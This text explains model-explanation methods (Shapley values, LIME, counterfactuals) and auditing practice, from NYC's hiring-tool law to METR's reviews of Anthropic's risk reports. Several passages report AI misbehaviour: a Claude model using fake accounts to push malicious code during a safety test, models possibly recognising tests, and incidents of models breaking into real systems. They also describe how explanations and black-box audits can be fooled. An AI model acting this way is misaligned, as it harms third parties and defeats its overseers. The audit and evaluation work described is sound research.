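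A **partial dependence plot** shows the direction and shape of an input's average effect. To draw one for income, an analyst sets the income in every application to €20,000, leaves everything else as it was, and averages the model's predictions. The analyst then repeats this for €25,000, €30,000 and so on:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, other inputs of case i)

Here f is the model, v is the chosen value and n is the number of cases.

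Opposite effects can cancel out in this average. Molnar and colleagues generated data in which each unit increase in x₂ lowered the outcome by 6 when x₃ was negative and raised it by 6 otherwise. They trained a forest of 500 trees on 1,000 of these cases. The plot for x₂ was almost flat, wrongly suggesting that x₂ hardly mattered. When they drew a separate curve for each case, some rose and others fell. Such curves show that x₂ interacts with another input but don't identify which one. A heat map of x₂ and x₃ would show the interaction, but the analyst has to think to draw it. A model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs to check and 1,140 groups of three.

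### Dividing one prediction among its inputs

A refused applicant wants to know about one prediction, not an average. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the difference between that prediction and a baseline among the inputs. The share of input j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of inputs and S runs through every set of inputs that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. Most models cannot run with blanks, so the software fills in the unknown inputs from other cases and averages the results. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

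Suppose lender A fills in missing values with those of one typical borrower, who has no missed payments and low debt. An applicant has missed payments and high debt. The model predicts a 10 percent risk of default with neither fact known, 20 percent with only the missed payments known, 15 percent with only the high debt known and 45 percent with both known.

| Order in which the facts become known | Added by missed payments | Added by high debt |
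|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, then debt | 10 points | 25 points |
| Debt, then missed payments | 30 points | 5 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 points | 15 points |

The shares add up to 35 points, which is the rise from 10 to 45 percent.

Lender B's model is purely additive. It also predicts 10 percent with neither fact and 45 percent with both, but 30 percent with only the missed payments and 25 percent with only the high debt. Missed payments add 20 points and high debt adds 15, whichever is added first. The applicant therefore gets the same explanation from both lenders.

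Suppose both lenders refuse anyone whose risk is above 22 percent. If the applicant had low debt, lender A would predict a risk of 20 percent and approve the loan, while lender B would predict 30 percent and refuse it. The applicant knows which inputs matter but not how they combine.

At lender A, 20 of the 35 points arise only when both facts are present (45 − 20 − 15 + 10 = 20), and the formula splits them equally between the two. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced an extension that reports such pair effects separately, which would reveal the difference between the two lenders. The paper also made exact Shapley values practical for tree ensembles. Calculating them directly is slow because the number of input sets to consider doubles with each added input and exceeds a million for 20 inputs.

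For an additive model, a Shapley value adds little to the curves. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that an input's Shapley value for a person equals the height of the input's curve for that person minus the curve's average height. Anyone who has the curves can read this off.

### Simple stand-ins for a complex model

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", imitates a complex model in the neighbourhood of one case. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe how it works (SHAP is the usual software for Shapley values):

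1. Make many altered copies of the case by adding random noise to its inputs.
2. Run the complex model on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a small linear model that reproduces the complex model's outputs as closely as possible, with a penalty for each input it uses.

The weights of the linear model indicate which changes to this case would move the prediction, and in which direction. They apply only to nearby cases, and someone has to decide what counts as nearby. Income may appear irrelevant in a narrow neighbourhood, because few trees split on incomes between €29,000 and €31,000, but appear to be the main factor in a wider one.

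An anchor is a rule that stands in for the model locally, such as "refused if there are two or more missed payments and debt is over €10,000". Its precision is the share of cases fitting the rule that get the predicted result. At a precision of 95 percent, the rule is wrong for one in twenty of the people it covers, and it does not predict the result for anyone else.

**Whole-model surrogates** imitate the complex model across all cases. An analyst trains a small tree on the forest's decisions instead of the real outcomes, then counts how often the two agree on new cases. The tree's simple rules roughly reproduce the lender's decisions, but the tree can reach those decisions from different inputs than the forest uses.

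Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a model fitted to the scores can reproduce them using race even if COMPAS never does. In Rudin's view, such a model summarises trends in the predictions and should not be called an explanation.

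### "You would have been approved if"

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. In its strict form, it is the smallest such change:

minimise ‖c‖ subject to decision(x + c) ≠ decision(x)

Here x is the applicant's data, c is the change and ‖c‖ is its size. Lender A could tell the applicant, "You would have been approved with low debt." Staff can confirm this by running the model once, without knowing how it combines its inputs. At lender B, neither change is enough alone, so the search would return both. The two lenders' counterfactuals therefore differ, even though their Shapley values were identical.

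A single counterfactual leaves out other changes that would also have led to approval. Lender A, for example, would also have approved an applicant with high debt and no missed payments. Which change counts as smallest depends on how the lender weighs €1,000 of debt against a year of employment, and the search may return an impossible change, such as becoming younger, unless the lender excludes it.

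Another problem is that most software stops at a nearby change without proving it is the smallest. Günther and colleagues show a random forest in which the decision flips back a short distance from the counterfactual. An applicant told that a debt of €8,000 would have been low enough might still be refused at €7,900. The lender can guard against this by testing values around the suggestion before sending it.

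### Different methods, different answers

Data scientists often apply several of these methods to the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools, and 21 had seen methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another.

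Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. One of their models was a neural network that used seven inputs to predict whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as high risk. For several defendants, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the inputs' importance in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation). Disagreement was greater on the German credit data, which have 20 inputs. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

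These results don't carry over directly to forests and boosted trees. Four of the six methods use gradients, which measure how fast a network's output changes with each input, and tree ensembles have none. For tree models, the comparison covered only LIME and a version of SHAP. Some disagreement between methods is also expected, because a gradient and a Shapley value measure different things. This disagreement becomes a problem when a lender gives an applicant one method's ranking as "the reasons" for a refusal.

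In a separate part of the study, 25 participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose between them. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition defeats the main purpose of an explanation, which is to reveal a model's surprising behaviour. Krishna and colleagues also report that 86 percent of practitioners had only personal rules of thumb or no way to settle disagreements in their own work, but that figure is based on only 14 people.

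*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This spares users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tabular data, found no method that was best in all settings, and recommends choosing a method by its measured accuracy rather than its reputation.

### Correlated inputs

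Most of these methods change one input while keeping the others fixed. If age and years of employment are both inputs, shuffling one of them can create a record of a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The training data contained no such people, so the model's predictions for them may be arbitrary. Yet these predictions count towards permutation importance, partial dependence and Shapley values as much as realistic ones.

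Conditional versions of these methods use only realistic combinations of inputs, but they measure something different. Molnar and colleagues illustrated this with a linear model that used two correlated inputs, x₂ and x₃. Ordinary permutation importance rated both as relevant. The conditional version rated only x₃ as relevant, because the other inputs already contained the information in x₂. A conditional method related to Shapley values rated every input as relevant, including those the model did not use.

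A lender using conditional Shapley values could give an applicant a reason based on a fact that its model does not use, so a buyer should ask which version of Shapley values a product uses. Molnar and colleagues suggest treating related inputs as a group, for example by shuffling age and years of employment together. They also warn that a correlation near zero does not prove that two inputs are unrelated, because the usual coefficient measures only straight-line relationships.

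### Explanations that a model owner can manipulate

LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases, which often look different from real ones. Slack and colleagues showed that an owner can exploit this with a model that discriminates against real people but behaves harmlessly on the artificial cases. Using data on reoffending, local crime rates and credit, they built models that decided purely by race or gender. When they disguised these models in this way, the explanations mostly listed harmless inputs as the main factors. SHAP was harder to fool than LIME but still failed in most cases.

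Owners can also mislead without altering the model. Because explanation methods can give different results for the same model, a company can try several and publish the explanation that looks best. Outsiders should therefore not treat an owner's explanation as evidence that a model is fair. Checking fairness requires tests on real cases.

### Whether an approximation is good enough

Rudin objects that nobody knows which cases an approximation gets wrong. This objection holds even when the model's owner is honest and the method is well chosen. Rudin adds that staff who suspect a mistake have to troubleshoot two models, the original and its approximation.

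*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that scientists learn a lot from simplified models, and that simplification does no harm as long as users know where these models are inaccurate. But Rudin argues that users usually don't know this.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) defends these explanations on the basis of their practical benefits. It cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also saw a map of the influential areas. In another experiment, by Wang and Yin, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that other studies found that explanations didn't help, or even made decisions worse. Better decisions also don't prove that an explanation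 is faithful, since a map shows only which parts of the image the network used.

How much harm a wrong explanation does depends on how people use it. A developer who sees that application numbers have large Shapley values can remove that column, retrain the model and compare the results. If the explanation was wrong, the developer loses a few hours. Günther and colleagues accept this kind of use, but not reliance on explanations in high-risk decisions. They cite Freiesleben and colleagues (2026), who show that such explanations are not enough to contest a decision.

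Approximate explanations can still help applicants find factual errors when they appeal a decision. Suppose an explanation gives missed payments as the main factor, and the applicant proves that one of them was a bank's mistake. The lender can correct the record and run the real model again, and the new result is exact even if the explanation was rough. But if the explanation omits the input that contains the error, the applicant may never think to check it. Lenders can reduce this risk by showing applicants all the data the model used. An approximation is much less helpful to an applicant who accepts the data but disputes the model's reasoning.

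### Measuring and guaranteeing faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common tests of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness measures how far the prediction falls when a tester removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest. Sufficiency measures how close the prediction stays to the original when the tester keeps only those inputs.

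The two tests can favour different explanations. Suppose an applicant has late card payments, late phone bills and high debt, and that a model predicts the following risks:

| Facts known | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| All three | 90% |
| Late card payments, late phone bills or both, without high debt | 50% |
| High debt alone | 20% |
| High debt with either kind of late payment | 90% |

One explanation gives late card payments as the main reason and another gives high debt. Late card payments alone produce a risk of 50 percent, compared with 20 percent for high debt alone, so the first explanation scores higher on sufficiency. Removing the late card payments leaves the risk at 90 percent, because the late phone bills have the same effect, but removing the high debt cuts it to 50 percent, so the second explanation scores higher on comprehensiveness.

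*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals can occur between any two of three established measures, including these two. It concludes that the right measure depends on what an explanation is for. When the researchers applied this to the notices that US lenders send to refused applicants, the purpose of the notice settled only some of the choices.

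A vendor's claim that its explanations are "faithful" therefore means little unless the vendor names the test. Some tests are also too easy. One checks whether the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, which the formula for Shapley values guarantees. Lender A's shares of 20 and 15 points pass this test, but shares of 35 and 0 would pass too. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses another measure, which compares the importance of each input with the change in the prediction when a tester alters that input, and gives a score from −1 to 1.

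*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses a more direct test on explanations that language models write about boosted-tree models for diabetes, reoffending and credit. An evaluator derives five predictions from each explanation, each pairing an edit to the case with the result the explanation implies. The researchers also retrained each boosted-tree model without its most important input, such as prior crimes. A language model that still gives prior crimes as a reason is relying on general knowledge instead of the model it is supposed to explain.

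A lender could run a similar check on the explanations it gives for refusals. Staff would take a few hundred explanations, write down what each implies about a slightly different application, and run the model on that application to see whether the implication is correct. This would show how often the conclusions that applicants are likely to draw are wrong.

Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions on other cases that the prediction alone would have allowed. Shapley values are not informative in this sense for decision trees of unlimited depth, because for any set of decisions on a finite list of other applicants, some tree makes those decisions and still gives this applicant the same Shapley values. Adding explanations for more applicants does not solve the problem.

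Shapley values become informative if the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth. A counterfactual that is provably the smallest change is informative even without a limit, because no smaller change alters the decision. An anchor with 100 percent precision is also informative without a limit, because everyone who fits its rule gets the same decision.

These are worst-case results, and a real model may behave far more regularly than the trees in the proofs. Günther and colleagues also consider being informative only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can be informative while ruling out very little. Still, their work gives lenders a practical way to improve explanations by publishing facts about the model alongside them, such as a limit on its complexity or how stable its decisions are under small changes.

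Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes the model, not the world, as with the weights in Lipton's flu example. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that no gain in accuracy or faithfulness can close the gap between the two. For example, high debt may add 15 points to a loan applicant's predicted risk because it often accompanies unstable work. Paying off the debt would then lower the predicted risk without making the applicant any more likely to repay the loan.

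## Making a model auditable

People who cannot trace how a model reaches its outputs, or who doubt its owner's explanations, can still test how it treats real cases. These tests depend on model versions, records and outcomes that nobody can reliably recreate later, so a deployer has to prepare for an audit before using the model.

### What must exist before an audit

Suppose an employer buys a screening tool that gives each job application a score from 0 to 100 and recommends an interview for scores of 70 or more. An auditor would need:

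1. a fixed version of the whole system, including the cut-off of 70 and any software that prepares the data, with a record of when each version was in use;
2. logs of the tool's inputs and outputs for every application;
3. documents that describe the training data and the tool's intended use;
4. outcome data, such as the later performance of the people hired;
5. each applicant's sex, ethnicity or other relevant group, or a defensible estimate of it;
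6. written pass criteria, agreed before anyone sees the results.

To identify the exact version of a model, the vendor can compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters any part of the model file. If the code is the same before and after the audit, the auditor tested the file that the employer uses. An employer that uses a language model through a vendor's interface can't compute this code and has to trust the vendor not to change the model.

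Keeping complete logs is difficult. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model had broken into real systems, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff came across these transcripts while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

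Better record-keeping can't fill every gap in outcome data. The employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed, just as a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The employer can narrow the gap by interviewing a small random sample of applicants who scored below 70.

Many deployers also don't know which groups their applicants belong to. An auditor can estimate ethnicity from names and addresses, but mistakes make differences look smaller than they are. Suppose the tool recommends 40 percent of one group and 30 percent of another of equal size. If the estimate assigns a random fifth of each group to the other, the measured rates will be 38 and 32 percent, and the ten-point gap will look like six.

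Without pass criteria, an employer can search the results for a measure on which the tool does well. A usable criterion includes a threshold and a population, such as an AUC of at least 0.75 in every group with more than 500 applicants.

### An audit from start to finish

The auditor and the employer first agree on the scope. A narrow question, such as whether version 3.2 treated men and women differently when they applied for office jobs in 2026, is easier to answer than a broad one, such as whether the tool is fair. They also have to decide whether to include the recruiters' decisions. If recruiters often overrule the tool, an audit of its scores alone won't show how the employer treats applicants.

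They then settle what the auditor may see, which limits the tests that are possible. The auditor, not the employer, should draw the sample, and should draw it from the logs of all applications, including rejected ones. Small groups need special attention because their results are uncertain. The usual 95 percent margin of error for a rate p measured on n people is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a recommendation rate of 30 percent, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points with 50 applicants and 1.3 points with 5,000. An auditor who finds no significant difference for a group of 50 has therefore learned very little.

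The auditor can compare the tool's results across groups, using one or more fairness measures, or change one fact and run the tool again. For example, the auditor could take 2,000 applications with a year-long gap in employment, adjust the dates to close the gap, and compare the scores. If the scores rise by nine points on average, the tool penalises gaps, which may disadvantage parents.

For each finding, the auditor should report the version tested, the number of cases, the margin of error and whether the tool met the criterion. If the tool failed, the vendor repairs it, perhaps by removing the input that measures gaps between jobs. That may not be enough, because the model can still derive the gaps from the start and end dates of each job. The auditor therefore tests the repaired version, using new applications because the vendor could have fitted the tool to the old sample. The auditor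 also repeats the tests that the tool passed, in case the repair has made something else worse.

### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access. An auditor may have more than one.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can establish | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
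| Black-box | Outputs for any inputs the auditor chooses | Accuracy, differences between groups, the effect of changing an input | Failures on untried inputs; which part of the system caused a result |
| Grey-box | Some internal values too, such as the probabilities behind an answer | How close a case came to a different result; failures that need a more efficient search | Most of the internal computation |
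| White-box | The full model, including its weights and gradients, and the ability to retrain it | Failures that need a directed search; information the model holds internally; harmful abilities that lie dormant | Why the builders made their choices |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, internal test results and help from staff | The source of a flaw; whether the builders knew about it and what they did | How the model behaves on new cases |

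An auditor can prove that a model has a failure by querying it, but no finite number of queries can prove that it has none without further assumptions about the model. Full access makes the search for failures more efficient, because the auditor can use the gradients to work towards a failure step by step instead of guessing.

Full access also lets an auditor test what information a model holds. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an auditor wants to know whether a language model panders to users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only look for pandering in the model's answers, but full access also allows them to train a simple classifier to tell conservative from liberal users by the numbers the model computes internally. If the classifier fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. An auditor could check in the same way whether a neural hiring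 tool infers applicants' sex. Neither failure nor success would be conclusive, because the classifier may be too simple to find the information, and a model may hold information that it doesn't use.

A developer that knows the test cases can also undermine black-box tests by correcting the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The disguised models that Slack and colleagues built would be hard to expose through artificial queries because they discriminated only against real people. An auditor with the code could find the component that detects artificial cases.

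*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should at least include queries, because they give concrete evidence about the actual system, work for every type of model, and show how the system would behave in practice. Documents alone can't do this. This position is compatible with the other paper's, which explains what an auditor misses by relying only on queries.

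Much of the argument for white-box access concerns neural networks. A boosted-tree credit model has no gradients, and an auditor can run millions of queries on it with little compute. The auditor would usually learn more from the training data and a record of how the lender chose the model's inputs than from the model file.

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no external audit of a leading AI system that had gone beyond querying the system and reading limited documents. Access has since widened. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts, written answers and interviews with staff. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot that let assessors use internal models and read their raw reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an answer.

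### Objections from companies, and proposed answers

Companies object that auditors could leak a model or the methods behind it, which could destroy a trade secret and, if the model is powerful, help people misuse it. Some companies also dispute the benefits of giving auditors access. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They add that companies also have reason to limit access because an audit may expose weak performance or poor risk management.

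Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard. With a technical one, the auditor sends calculations to the company's servers, which run them on the full model and return only the results. The auditor can develop these calculations on a mock model first. A clever combination of requests could still allow someone to reconstruct the weights, so the researchers suggest a procedure for companies to challenge particular requests and have someone rule on them.

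Auditors can also work on site in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly has over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Legal safeguards include confidentiality agreements and penalties like those that apply to financial auditors. Companies already accept a similar risk of leaks from their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

A narrower method uses cryptography to prove which model a bank used without revealing the model. The bank publishes a code that commits it to one model. For each decision, it produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone confirm that the committed model produced the score but discloses nothing else about the model. Applicants can then be sure that the bank used the version the auditor approved. Producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model, so the method suits a small credit model better than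 a large language model. It also can't show that the applicant's data were correct or that the auditor chose good tests.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144 tests whether legislation can make employers commission audits. The city passed it in 2021 and has enforced it since July 5, 2023. It covers tools based on machine learning, statistics or similar methods that produce a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must:

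- have an independent auditor test it for bias no more than a year before using it;
- publish a summary of the results on its website;
- tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

The auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

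The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If the tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. If the tool only gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants.

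The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail an audit. It also doesn't require evidence that the tool picks good employees. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, and they calculate the ratios without applicants whose sex or ethnicity is unknown. An employer without enough data of its own may use data from other employers or test data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected audits carried out under the law. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, lists data requirements, coverage of demographic groups and impact ratios among the areas that need work. Their company sells audit software, so it would benefit from stricter rules, but the gaps are visible in the law itself.

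Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found reports from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition. An outsider who finds no audit report therefore can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law.

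The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had much the same difficulty. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller examined the department's work in December 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's team found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the department had found one. The department had particular trouble with the most important cases, in which employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

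Timko and Schmidt list other failings in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, including inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records, few investigations on the department's own initiative and weak checks of the bias audits it received. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because applicants who don't know a tool screened them have no reason to complain. The department has accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. A public register of hiring tools would address the underlying problem by letting inspectors see which audits were missing.

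### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An auditor can calculate an impact ratio in minutes. METR examined whether some of the most capable language models might cause a catastrophe, which is a much harder question. Anthropic publishes a report on such risks every few months, and the August 2026 edition has 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

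Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its argument is based on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm in most scenarios. The company concludes that the risk is low.

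In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could check Anthropic's reasoning but not the records behind it. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the limits of the models' abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

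The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally skilled reviewer with only the public version would have overrated the monitoring.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's feedback. But the right to veto makes published reviews harder to interpret as a group, because readers can't know whether a company has blocked others.

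Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. A Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Under the arrangement it describes, Anthropic can no longer veto publication, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

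The auditor's wider access did not give the public much more to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But it reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment where another expert might disagree.

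METR's conclusions do not suggest that access made it lenient. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on the same access, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the February edition of the report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

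### How audits fail

An auditor who depends on the audited company has a reason to be lenient. Local Law 144 bars auditors with a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but one of these companies still chooses the auditor and pays the fee. An auditor who reports poor results may lose next year's contract. A regulator could remove this incentive by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on the companies that use such tools.

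Auditors can depend on AI companies for more than money. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's published criticisms are evidence that these ties have not silenced it. They don't resolve the concern about authority, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't send its regulator's inspectors away.

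An audit can also be done honestly and carefully but use the wrong data. A vendor might have its screening tool tested on pooled applications to retail chains, and a hospital might then use the tool to hire nurses. The published ratios would be weak evidence of how the tool screens nurses, whose qualifications and career paths differ from those of retail applicants. The hospital should compare its own applicants with those in the audit before relying on the result, and repeat the tests on its own applications once it has enough.

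Changes made after the audit cause a similar problem. Local Law 144 requires an audit only once a year, so a vendor could retrain its tool two months after one, and for the next ten months the published figures would describe a version no longer in use. Lowering the cut-off from 70 to 60 can change the impact ratios even if the model stays the same. A contract can require the vendor to report every change and can specify which ones trigger a new test.

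The hardest failure to detect is a system behaving differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model may do something similar without being programmed to. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to push malicious code on a real software developer. Newer Claude models behaved better in later tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or the models' awareness of being tested. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

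Auditors can reduce the problem by relying less on tests that are easy to recognise. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes simulated deployment and monitoring of internal use alongside fixed tests. For a hiring tool, the auditor could submit test applications through the employer's ordinary website and compare the scores with those of closely matched real applications in the logs. A consistent difference would mean the system was recognising the test applications, or the employer was not using the version it gave the auditor.

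## Validating a fully opaque model

An audit shows how a model treats the cases the auditor tested. When nobody can inspect how a model works, nearly all the evidence for validating it has to come from such tests. Whether a deployer can rely on the model therefore depends on how closely the test cases resemble those it will handle in use.

### Why these models resist explanation

A deep network works in layers, and a typical layer computes

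h = max(0, Wx + b)

Here x is the list of numbers entering the layer, W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and max(0, ·) replaces negative results with zero. Each number in h is the output of one neuron, and the next layer takes h as its input. The arithmetic is simple, but models do a lot of it. The heart-murmur detectors compared in *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* had about 1 million to 30 million parameters, and the largest language models have trillions.

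An ordinary neural network is hard to inspect partly because of its size, but also because almost any weight can affect any prediction, whereas each applicant follows one short path through even a very large decision tree. Nobody decides what the network's neurons represent, either. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) describes the standard account, called superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if a late payment produces the values (1, 0), a new job (−0.5, 0.87) and high debt (−0.5, −0.87). A value of −0.5 on the first neuron could then mean either a new job or high debt.

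Tabular foundation models complicate validation further because they compute each prediction from the whole table of past cases. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a network with 220 million parameters that accepts up to a million past cases. The network encodes each value partly by its rank among the past values in the same column. If the lender adds richer borrowers to the table, an applicant's income of €30,000 drops in rank, and the prediction may change even though the applicant's details are the same. An auditor therefore has to hold both the table and the network constant.

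Large language models accept free text, so there is no set list of inputs to rank by importance. Their output is also usually partly random, so the same job application may get a different rating on a second run.

### New sites and later dates

The usual test on a random share of the original data can badly overstate how well an opaque model will work elsewhere. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on unseen X-rays from those two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana.

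Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2 percent) than in the NIH images (1.2 percent), and a network could tell which institution an image came from more than 99.9 percent of the time. A model could therefore score well without recognising pneumonia. About 91 percent of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of those without it came from NIH. Suppose a model gave every Mount Sinai image the same risk score and every NIH image a lower one. Given a random pair of images, one with pneumonia and one without, it would rank them correctly 73 percent of the time (0.91 × 0.80). Another 25 percent of pairs would be ties, which count as half, so its AUC would be about 0.86. When Zech and colleagues tested their network within each institution, where this shortcut is useless, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

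They then built artificial training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each institution. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When the rates differed tenfold, it did better on images from the original institutions but not on those from Indiana. The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the figure of 0.815 is uncertain (the 95 percent interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885). In two of the study's five comparisons, performance did not fall significantly at a new site.

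Collecting data from a single region doesn't remove the problem. Researchers at the University of Washington tried this with networks that detect COVID-19 on X-rays, expecting fewer misleading differences between the images. According to the university's Allen School (2021), the networks still performed worse on outside data.

A careless split between training and test data can inflate a model's results even before external testing. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* describes a model for 15 eye diseases. Its developers first split the data by image, so photographs of one patient could appear in both sets. When they split the data by patient instead, the F1 score fell from 0.931 to 0.623 but the AUC fell only from 0.976 to 0.934, so a buyer who saw only the AUC would have missed most of the decline in performance.

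Local retraining can recover some of the performance a model loses at a new hospital. *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection* reports a model for detecting tears in the aorta whose AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.67 at an outside hospital and rose to 0.74 after training on that hospital's data.

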